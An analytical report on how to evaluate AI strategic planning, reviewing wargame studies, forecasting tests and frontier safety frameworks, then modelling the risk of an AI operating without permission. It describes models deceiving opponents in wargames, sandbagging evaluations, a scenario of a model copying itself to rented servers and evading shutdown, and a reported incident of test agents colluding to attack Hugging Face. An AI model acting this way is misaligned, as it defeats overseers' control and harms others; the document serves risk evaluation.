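In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave people and models the same crisis. They recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional 2026 standoff near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. The team first recommended rules for opening fire, including rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire caused casualties among the militia. The team then recommended a response.

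GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. In each of the 80 games per setup, a single model wrote the whole discussion of a six-person team and then chose the team's actions.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The more capable models resembled the experts less, but this doesn't mean they planned worse, because Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best action. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets.

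The president's orders were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at the Chinese boats, despite the order to avoid escalation. It may have given the first order so much weight that it ignored the third.

All three models chose more aggressive actions when they wrote out a discussion first than when they named the team's actions directly. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the discussion brought their aggressiveness closer to the experts'. Whether a model appears more or less aggressive than people can therefore depend on how researchers run it, even when the crisis is the same.

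The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed with one another. When Lamparth and colleagues described all of a team's members as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, the team's choices didn't change significantly. This is a weakness in a planner as well as in a stand-in for human players, because a planner has to expect different moves from a pacifist than from a sociopath. These models are long out of date, but few later studies have had as many experts do the same task as the AI.

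### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models play against each other, with no human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once.

Each turn, both sides choose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Every option has a number that the models can't see, such as 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. With some exceptions, the side that chose the higher number gains territory in proportion to the gap. A side wins immediately if its lead in territory is large enough. Otherwise, the side ahead when time runs out wins.

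The table gives wins and losses, leaving out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline of 12 to 20 turns | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Twelve games per model are too few to establish which model is best. Even GPT-5.2's change from winning none of four games to winning six of eight would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Its escalation is stronger evidence that its behavior changed. It reached the level of a nuclear strike in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne suggests that training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance.

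However, the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, and some included wording that encouraged nuclear war. In one, the instructions stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". No scenario without a deadline had similar wording. The best evidence that the deadline itself led to escalation comes from a race for mineral deposits, where the instructions set a limit of 15 turns and didn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 played it twice against other models, and both times it escalated to nuclear strikes and won.

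The wins are a poor measure of planning because the rules favor whichever side escalates further. Escalation also wears down both sides' forces, but a leader with enough territory still wins even if their cities are destroyed. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne finds this alarming, but a player trying to win under these rules has little reason to concede. A simple script that launched several nuclear strikes every turn might have done well, and without one for comparison we can't tell how much planning contributed to the wins.

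Each model also had to predict its opponent's next action before choosing its own, which tests one part of planning more directly. Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149, and GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponent's aggression. The scale's steps are uneven, so an error of 85 points can be the difference between a diplomatic protest and air strikes deep in enemy territory, or less than one step between two nuclear options. Measuring the errors in steps instead of points would make them easier to interpret.

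### Saying one thing and doing another

Each turn, the models also declared what they intended to do, but they were free to do something else. They chose the declaration and the action in the same stage of the turn, so a later change of plan can't explain a false declaration, though it might for CICERO.

Payne counts a declaration as honest if the action falls within 50 points of it. By this measure, 75% of GPT-5.2's declarations were honest, compared with 72% of Claude's and 50% of Gemini's. Claude's actions below 200 points matched its declarations 84% of the time, but 60% of its actions above 500 points went further than it had declared. Payne concludes that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later.

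How Payne measures honesty probably explains some of this pattern. A leader who announces a diplomatic protest (3 points) but orders a border incursion (50 points) counts as honest, while a leader who announces a limited nuclear strike but goes one step further counts as dishonest, because that step is 125 points higher. Payne also groups the turns by what the model did rather than by what it announced, and extreme actions are more likely to exceed an announcement than to fall short of it.

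Random accidents in the game also sometimes raise a nuclear action by one to three steps. Payne lists one of GPT-5.2's moves as 1,000, although the model had chosen 725. If the honesty figures use the raised numbers, they count accidents as deceit. A better measure would leave out accidents, count steps instead of points, and group turns by what the model announced.

It is also unclear whether the false declarations could fool anybody. Payne writes in one place that an opponent must judge them before acting, but elsewhere that the opponent sees them only on the following turn, alongside the action. A declaration that arrives with the action can't disguise it, though a run of honest ones could still build a reputation for honesty that a model could later exploit. The models did write about doing this in their private reasoning, where Gemini called its unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait".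 This is good evidence that models can include deception in a plan, but weaker evidence that they can carry it out.

In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched several nuclear strikes near the deadline, when Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. Payne is unsure whether this apparent deception was intentional. The deadline could explain the switch just as well, since a late strike leaves the other side hardly any time to respond.

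### How often the models used nuclear weapons

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). That figure covers every action numbered 450 or higher, but two of those, 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities rather than strikes. He mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat in a game that had not reached nuclear use. If these account for three of the 20 games, the models used nuclear weapons in 17 games, or 81%, which is still very high.

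Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that an accident escalated to the maximum.

### The model or its objective?

An earlier paper, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had also reported some form of escalation in all five models tested. The analysts League and Dawson therefore expected escalation when they ran their own crisis wargame. Their War on the Rocks essay, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), describes three versions of a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with AI players on both sides.

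In the first version, the players set their own goals. They demonstrated nuclear weapons without attacking anyone and avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrating nuclear weapons. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

League and Dawson suggest that AI players escalate because of the objectives a game gives them rather than a disposition in the model. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had earlier blamed the training data, which they think contain far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson acknowledge that a few runs of each version can't settle the question. If "a few" means three, even a result with nuclear use in every run of one version and none of the other would occur by chance one time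 in ten. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so the missing objective may not explain why the first two versions stayed peaceful.

Payne's games show that escalation also depends on which model is playing. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini were threatening each other's cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. It would be useful to know how much of the escalation comes from the model and how much from other factors.

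An evaluator could answer this by varying the features separately within one crisis. The players could have no set objective, an order to settle the dispute on their own terms, or an order to avoid war. They could choose moves from a menu or write their own, and escalation could gain territory or nothing. This gives 12 versions (3 × 2 × 2), each played by several models. All the models should face the same fixed opponent, because a restrained model might escalate only in response to an aggressive one.

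Detecting a rise in nuclear use from 20% to 40% takes about 80 games on each side of a comparison. Each game can count toward several comparisons, so 20 games of each version, or 240 per model, would be enough to measure the average effect of each feature. League and Dawson point out that AI players can play hundreds of games in hours. The table shows three results the experiment might produce, with invented rates of nuclear use.

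| Model A, no objective | Model A, told to settle the dispute | Model B, no objective | Model B, told to settle the dispute | Likely source of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% | The objective |
| 10% | 15% | 70% | 75% | The model |
| 10% | 15% | 10% | 80% | A disposition in model B that only the objective brings out |

GPT-5.2's response to deadlines resembles the pattern in the last row. An evaluator who tested such a model only in open-ended crises would wrongly conclude that it was safe. Detecting this kind of combined effect reliably would take more than 20 games of each version.

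The experiment would also need human players. Running one model a thousand times measures that model precisely, but League and Dawson compare this to weighing meat with a thumb on the scale, where repetition never reveals the error. If officers given the same order and rules also chose to use nuclear weapons, the game would explain that choice better than the model would. Officers can't play 240 games, so they would have to focus on the two or three versions in which the models differed most.

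All of this would still measure behaviour. To measure planning, the designers would have to decide in advance how much the disputed land is worth and how much to deduct for a destroyed city, then score each side on the total. Officers and models would also have to face the same opponents, as entrants in the Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament will.

### The claim that a doctrine model beat human plans

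Another way to compare models with officers is to have both write plans and let experts choose between them. In *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026) trained a model on military doctrine, campaign histories and other strategic writing, then had it write plans of 20 to 50 pages for 127 scenarios. They report that experts preferred its plans in 62.3% of comparisons with human plans, and that its plans scored an average of 8.42 out of 10, against 7.89 for the human plans.

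Imanov and colleagues describe the human baseline only as "human expert plans (N=47)". They don't explain who wrote the plans, how long the writers had or what information they received. A plan an officer wrote in an afternoon would be a much weaker baseline than one a staff had worked on for months.

The judges were 47 senior officers, from colonels to four-star generals and admirals, with an average of 23 years' experience. Forty-seven strategists of the same ranks and average experience had annotated the plans that the model learned from. Experts had also chosen between pairs of plans, and the model was trained further to match their choices. If the judges, annotators and experts were the same people, the judges were grading a model trained on their own preferences. Imanov and colleagues also don't say whether the judges knew which plans came from the model.

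Of the 127 scenarios, 89 were historical, and the training data included histories of thousands of military operations. The paper describes no step to keep the test scenarios out of that data, so it may have included the outcomes of some campaigns the model was tested on. Officers also know some military history, but not the histories of thousands of operations.

Imanov and colleagues don't give the number of comparisons behind the 62.3%, so its precision is also in doubt. The 95% interval would be 54% to 71% if they made one comparison per scenario, but if they made one per human plan, it would be 48% to 76%, which includes an even match.

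They also report an *F* statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them. For five groups of equal size,

*F* = (*n* × variance of the group averages) / (average variance within the groups)

where *n* is the number of scores in each group. The published test implies 47 scores per group, and the published averages and standard deviations then give an *F* of about 34. Imanov and colleagues report 47.3. This could be a simple slip, but it is a reason to want the raw scores.

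The doctrine model would be difficult for outsiders to check because its weights and some of its training data are not public, and the paper reports no independent replication. The paper compares it with general-purpose models including GPT-4 and Claude 2, both from 2023, so the result doesn't show how it compares with current models.

Even a flawless version of this study would measure only which plans senior officers prefer. As with the DASH-3 plans, no enemy responded to any of them. The training also rewarded agreement with established doctrine, which helps allies coordinate but makes a plan easier to predict for an enemy who has studied the same doctrine. The 62.3% result deserves very little weight until someone repeats the comparison with independent judges who don't know who wrote each plan.

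### Picking successful ventures

The best-known recent comparison in business is much sounder but tests a narrower ability. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) asked people and models to predict which live Kickstarter crowdfunding projects would raise the most money. The projects had launched after the models' training ended and the predictions came before the results, so no model could have memorised an answer.

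According to NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?*, the best model picked the more successful of two ventures nearly four times in five, and the best human did so about three times in five. Csaszar and colleagues also compared the predicted ranking of the ventures with the actual one, and found correlations between 0.04 and 0.45 for the people and above 0.60 for several leading models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 0.74.

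Such a gap matters more when a company has many ventures to screen. Suppose the best of eight ventures must win three comparisons in a row to be chosen. Someone who is right in 80% of comparisons has a 51% chance of choosing it (0.8³), while someone who is right in 60% has a 22% chance (0.6³).

Each model's 870 comparisons are limited evidence because they appear to cover only 30 projects, with every pair compared twice, once in each order. With 30 projects, the 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.9 for the best model's correlation and 0.1 to 0.7 for the best human's. A second set of projects could therefore narrow the gap considerably or widen it.

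NYU Stern also reports that neither averaging many people's predictions nor combining people with AI beat the best model working alone. This result may discourage managers from overruling a good model, but the researchers knew which model was best only after the results came in, and a manager has to choose one beforehand.

Like the Metaculus Cup, the study tests foresight rather than planning against a rival, since nobody changes a Kickstarter project to make a prediction wrong. A rival's response can change which decision is right. Suppose a company can enter one of two markets, and at current prices it would earn $10 million a year in the first and $6 million in the second. If the leading firm in the first market would respond by cutting its prices until the company earned only $2 million, the company should enter the second, even though a forecast based only on current prices would favor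 the first.

An auction would bring the Kickstarter test closer to planning. Models and fund managers could bid against one another for stakes in the same ventures. A bidder who had spotted a good venture would have to avoid bidding so eagerly that the others noticed, and the others would try to work out what each bid meant.

### Managers and models in the same market

The most informative business test would have models and experienced managers run competing firms, but published examples are hard to find. Parts of such a test exist, since *Market-Bench* and *ERPBench* provide markets for models and business schools have long had simulations for people.

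In *Market-Bench* (2026), models with limited budgets and inventories buy stock, set prices and write advertisements in a shared economy. The advertisements determine which consumers can see a firm. This link is realistic, but a model that writes well could beat a better planner unless the advertisements were standardized. *ERPBench* (2026) also tests models on running a business in competitive markets.

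*AI Combines, Humans Socialise* (2026) describes a commercial simulation in which student teams each try to turn around a struggling company. Every round, the teams enter their decisions, the software sets them against one another, and each company gets results for finance, sales, staff and production. The teams study these results before deciding again.

An evaluator could assign some of the companies in such a simulation to models and the rest to working managers. A model can read the about 600 pages of documentation and teaching materials in moments, but the managers would need several days to prepare. Each group of players should play the same market several times, with the companies reassigned between runs.

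Final profits alone would not show whether a manager or model had planned against rivals or merely run an efficient factory. To test this, the evaluator could control one company and cut its prices sharply halfway through some games. Comparing those games with the others would show how much profit each manager and model lost to the price cut and how many rounds they took to recover.

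## Judging the risk of autonomous operation from the results

A model's win rate against staff officers isn't the probability that it will cause harm. To get from one to the other, an evaluator can take six steps:

1. Name a scenario in which the AI acts without permission.
2. List the parts of the scenario that somebody would contest.
3. Find the evidence that bears on each part.
4. Allow for the AI's access, money and number of copies, and for the defenders' response.
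5. Assess separately whether the AI would attempt it.
6. State how uncertain the answer is and what would change it.

### A scenario and the people who would contest it

The scenario "the AI escapes" is too vague, because nobody could tell when the AI had succeeded. A more usable scenario might begin with a company that has a model buy its supplies. The model copies itself onto rented servers without permission. The developer finds out and tries to shut the copy down, but the copy is still running a year later.

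| What the AI has to do | Who contests it | Closest evidence | What the evidence tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy itself to outside servers | Security staff | Exercises on simulated networks | Defenders who respond |
| Rent the servers | Cloud companies' fraud staff | Persuasion experiments | Listeners who are already suspicious |
| Earn enough to pay the rent | Competitors and banks | Simulated businesses | Real customers, frozen accounts |
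| Move when a cloud company closes its account | All of these people, once warned | Wargames and long strategy games | Opponents who can change the rules |

A wargame score is mainly relevant to the last row. A model that wins every wargame could still run out of money within two months or be unable to copy itself anywhere.

The same score can also mean very different risks in different jobs. A purchasing model that needs a manager's approval for every payment has far fewer resources to act with than one that can spend €50,000 unsupervised. Running more copies of a model allows more attempts, but also gives defenders more chances to notice one. The evaluator has to estimate how soon somebody would notice an attempt, who else they would warn, and how quickly those people could act.

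A wargame can't show whether the model would attempt any of this, because the model is following instructions to fight. A better test gives the model an ordinary task that an unauthorised action would make easier, and counts how often the model takes that action. The evaluator should vary the task, since a model's behaviour can change with its objective, as GPT-5.2's did when Payne's crisis games had a deadline.

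The risk estimate will usually be a range. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), from OpenAI, is an example of judging risk under uncertainty. The company's tests of Astra, a model it had not yet released, had shown large advances in hacking. After also consulting experts, it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities, the top level in its safety rules. "Cannot rule out" is a much easier standard to meet than proof of danger. Using it is sensible when a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm, as long as the evaluator also specifies what evidence would rule the danger out.

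### The European rules

The most detailed official procedure is in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the law behind it, which the European Commission could enforce from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Loss of control is one of four risks that every company signing the Code must assess. Samwald and colleagues define it as the risk of humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The company must write scenarios for it and estimate the probability and severity of harm, either in numbers or in words such as "unlikely" and "high impact".

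The Code also lists 14 capabilities that can be sources of risk. One is "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", and others include operating autonomously, evading human oversight and self-replication. It would be better to list planning and forecasting separately, since the best forecasting bots now roughly match professional forecasters without having to plan against an opponent. Other lists cover a model's tendencies, such as seeking power, and its circumstances, such as its access to tools and the balance between attackers and defenders.

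For loss of control, the Code requires the company to define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin. But the company chooses the tiers, and it could include a contest against professional strategists in them, though the Code doesn't require one. Companies have to report how their models compare with human baselines only "where applicable".

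The Code's security rules require companies to protect unreleased models against attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and attack infrastructure already in place. A threshold for strategic planning could also be defined by comparison with professionals. A model might reach it by doing as well as ten experienced planners with the same time and budget, against opponents who respond.

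### The companies' own thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) assesses this risk by looking at a model's instrumental reasoning, meaning its ability to work out what would help achieve a goal. A model reaches the framework's "stealth and situational awareness" level when it can use this reasoning to learn about where it is running and get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

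This level compares the model with the people and software overseeing it, rather than with the best human planners. That comparison is more relevant to the risk, because an AI might get past a tired supervisor even if it couldn't outperform the best humans at anything. But it doesn't show whether the AI could keep operating for a year after the supervisor noticed.

The previous version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, treated its instrumental reasoning levels as exploratory and had no explicit criteria for deciding when the risk was acceptable. Under the 2026 version, Google DeepMind may accept the risk if safeguards reduce it enough, or if the company judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement but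 objects that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The threshold applies once such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects it to apply first to AI used inside AI companies, where a system could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their safety.

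An AI that people already trust can do harm with only moderate planning skill because it doesn't need to outplan them, just as a dishonest accountant doesn't need to be a great strategist. The skill level at which autonomous operation becomes risky therefore depends much more on the AI's access than a wargame result does.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "long-range autonomy" as a research category, meaning an area that could pose a risk of severe harm but doesn't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. The research categories also include autonomous replication and deliberate underperformance in tests. When OpenAI introduced these categories in 2025, it was still developing ways to evaluate them. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, so its treatment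 of long-range autonomy may change. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control much as the EU does, but adds autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The EU Code, Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's policy have no threshold that compares AI strategic planning with that of professionals. Both companies have such thresholds for AI research. To reach Google DeepMind's highest level for research, a model must be able to fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is the probable cause. AI companies employ hundreds of researchers and can see what it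 would take to replace them. They don't employ military strategists in similar numbers, which may be part of the reason nobody has written an equivalent threshold for strategy.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to following those recommendations if other companies don't. It requires a public report on the risks every three to six months.

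### A proposed limit relative to people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should become relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations to set common benchmarks.

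Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. An evaluator can compute perplexity from the model's probabilities without a harness or an opponent, which removes many of the ways a test can go wrong. To compare scores, companies would have to use the same text and divide it into pieces in the same way, or adjust for the difference.

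Perplexity would be a poor substitute for a planning test. A model can predict text extremely well and still lose track of why it bought a footballer, and a perplexity score doesn't show what the model would do if a rival cut prices. But perplexity tends to improve as models become more capable in general, so it could give an early warning that other tests are due.

### Hacking tests and a real incident

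Some of the best evidence about contested steps comes from tests on computer networks. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a completion rate of 30% would imply a success rate of about 96.3% per step (0.3^(1/32)), and 60% would imply 98.4%. Cutting the error rate per step by a little more than half would therefore double the completion rate. But with only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by at least 30 percentage points about 26% of the time.

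The completion counts don't show how well either version would do against a security team that noticed the first step and changed the network. If no such team is present, the range is like METR's solo tasks and can't measure *r*, the chance that a retry works after somebody has seen the first attempt. An evaluator using the range for the purchasing scenario would need to add defenders or treat 60% as an optimistic figure for the AI.

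During the Institute's 122 runs on the live internet, a human maintainer, someone who looks after a piece of shared software, blocked a step by rejecting malicious code. This is more realistic than any simulated opponent, because the maintainer was doing a normal job. But one rejection doesn't show how often maintainers catch such code, and an AI could revise the code or try a less careful maintainer. What the AI does after the rejection matters as much for judging its planning as the rejection itself.

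The most serious incident so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident* instead describes a single agent escaping from its test environment.

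The agents averaged nearly 60 messages and files each. An evaluator who assumed that copies of a model would act separately would have badly misjudged this case. Communication can help agents divide the work and share what they learn, though it also leaves more evidence for investigators.

OpenAI's August account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and the press coverage date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after it ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. A scenario in which the developer switches off a misbehaving AI within the hour therefore needs more evidence than the developer's confidence that it could do so.

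The incident is weaker evidence about long-term planning. It lasted three days, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that the agents planned to survive for months against people trying to stop them. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. The agents didn't need to seek power to take part in a real attack, so an evaluator who tests only for power-seeking could miss a model that breaks into another company to do better on a test.

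### How little a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model fails at a task in all of *n* independent runs. The highest true success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Thirty failures in a row therefore still allow a success rate of about 10%. The table also gives the chance of at least one success in 30 real attempts if the true rate is this high.

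| Test runs, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 30 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 59% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9% |

If an AI fails every test run, that is very weak evidence that it will keep failing when it can make as many real attempts as there were test runs. To be 95% confident that the chance of even one success is below 5%, an evaluator needs about 58 test runs, all of them failures, for every real attempt the AI might make. Thirty attempts would require about 1,750 runs, which is practical for a card game but not for a wargame that takes two days.

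The calculation for real attempts assumes that defenders never learn. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 30 attempts give a 96% chance that at least one works. If the first attempt has the same 10% chance but each failure halves the odds of the next, the overall chance never rises above about 19%, however many attempts the AI makes. That lower figure depends on detection, because defenders can't learn from a failure they don't notice. Thirty copies trying at once would also give defenders no time to learn, though copies of one model may all fail for the same reason.

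Short tests can also miss failures that appear when a model works for a long time. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes its limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

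If a model had a 0.1% chance of taking an unauthorised action at each step, it would have a 22% chance of completing thirty 50-step tests without taking one. In a single real task of 2,000 steps, it would have an 86% chance of taking at least one.

### Doing worse in the test than outside it

All these figures assume that the test shows the model's full ability. Zang's football managers improved considerably when they got a harness with a memory, so 30 failures without one would have been little evidence of how they would perform with it. A model that recognises a test might also play badly on purpose, often called sandbagging, to avoid the restrictions that a good score would bring.

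More runs don't solve the problem of a poor harness or sandbagging. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is capable of a task. If it is capable, there is a 10% chance that a poor harness or sandbagging will make it fail every run; otherwise, it will succeed in half its runs. After five failures, the chance that the model is capable falls to 5.2%. After 30 failures it is 4.1%, and 3,000 more would leave it there. To learn more, the evaluator has to change the test.

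Samwald and colleagues require companies to minimise both problems, for example by giving the model more computing time, better tools and further training for the task. Companies must apply at least as much skill as the people who might misuse the model, and test it with tools that match those it is likely to have in use. Their safety margin must allow for tests that don't reveal the model's full abilities. Google DeepMind likewise notes that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company did when it assessed the risk.

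An AI acting without permission could write its own memory system or a program to track its rivals, so evaluators testing for autonomous operation should let the model build such tools during the test. FM-Bench's rules did not allow this.

Sandbagging is harder to detect than a bad harness. An evaluator can have the model play the same game under two conditions, telling it in one that a high score will lead to restrictions and in the other that it won't. A much lower score in the first condition would be strong evidence of sandbagging. Similar scores would be weaker evidence against it, because a model that suspected both tests would underperform in both. The evaluator can also look for odd patterns of errors, such as seeing through difficult deceptions but falling for simple ones.

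### A model that wins wargames and goes bankrupt

Suppose a model wins 15 of 20 wargames against experienced staff officers. It then runs a company for a simulated year in competition with working managers, but goes bankrupt in all ten attempts. Based on the wargames, it might handle the move to new servers in the purchasing scenario well, but the bankruptcies suggest that it would run out of money first.

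Ten failures in ten runs don't establish that the risk is low. They are still consistent with a 26% chance of surviving the year, and the records may show why the model failed. Suppose that in seven of the ten runs the model signed long leases and forgot about them. A list of current commitments could fix that. If the model then survives four of ten new runs with such a list, its chance of lasting a year is between about 12% and 74%.

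The next table combines this with the rest of the scenario. Each chance assumes that the AI has succeeded at everything in the rows above it. All the ranges except the one for the business result are judgements that another evaluator might reasonably dispute.

| What the AI has to do | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy itself to outside servers | 10% | 50% | Network exercises, marked down for live defenders |
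| Rent the servers | 50% | 90% | Some cloud companies will check less carefully than others |
| Pay the rent for a year | 12% | 74% | Four of ten simulated years |
| Move when accounts close | 20% | 70% | Fifteen of 20 wargames, marked down because real opponents can change the rules |
| All four | 0.1% | 23% | Product of the rows above |

The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, since every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. Adding the list of commitments, a simple change to the harness, nearly tripled the high figure, from 8% to 23%. If the model had lost most of its wargames, the evaluator might have put the last step at no more than 30%, and the high figure would have been 10%. On these assumptions, beating professionals roughly doubles the high figure.

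The evaluator also has to judge whether the model would try. If it has 200 chances to copy itself during ordinary tasks and takes none of them, the rate of attempts could still be as high as 1.5%, or higher if the model recognised the tests. If 1,000 companies use the model and each gives it one such chance, there could be 15 attempts. If each attempt had a 23% chance of producing a copy that lasts the year, three or four copies would last that long, although defenders would probably learn from the first few. If the rates were near the low end, there would probably be none.

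The evaluator could fairly judge that any single attempt is unlikely to last a year, but can't rule out that at least one would succeed among all the companies using the model. The evaluator should have low confidence in this judgement, because the range is so wide and the least certain estimates come from opinion. More wargames would narrow the range very little. Testing the model on a network with live defenders would help more, as would running the business simulation again with tools the model had built for itself.

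Neither contest covers the short-term risk that the same model makes one large unauthorised payment. That risk depends on how much the model can spend without approval and how quickly somebody would notice. The company could reduce it today by lowering the model's spending limit and having a person approve anything above it.
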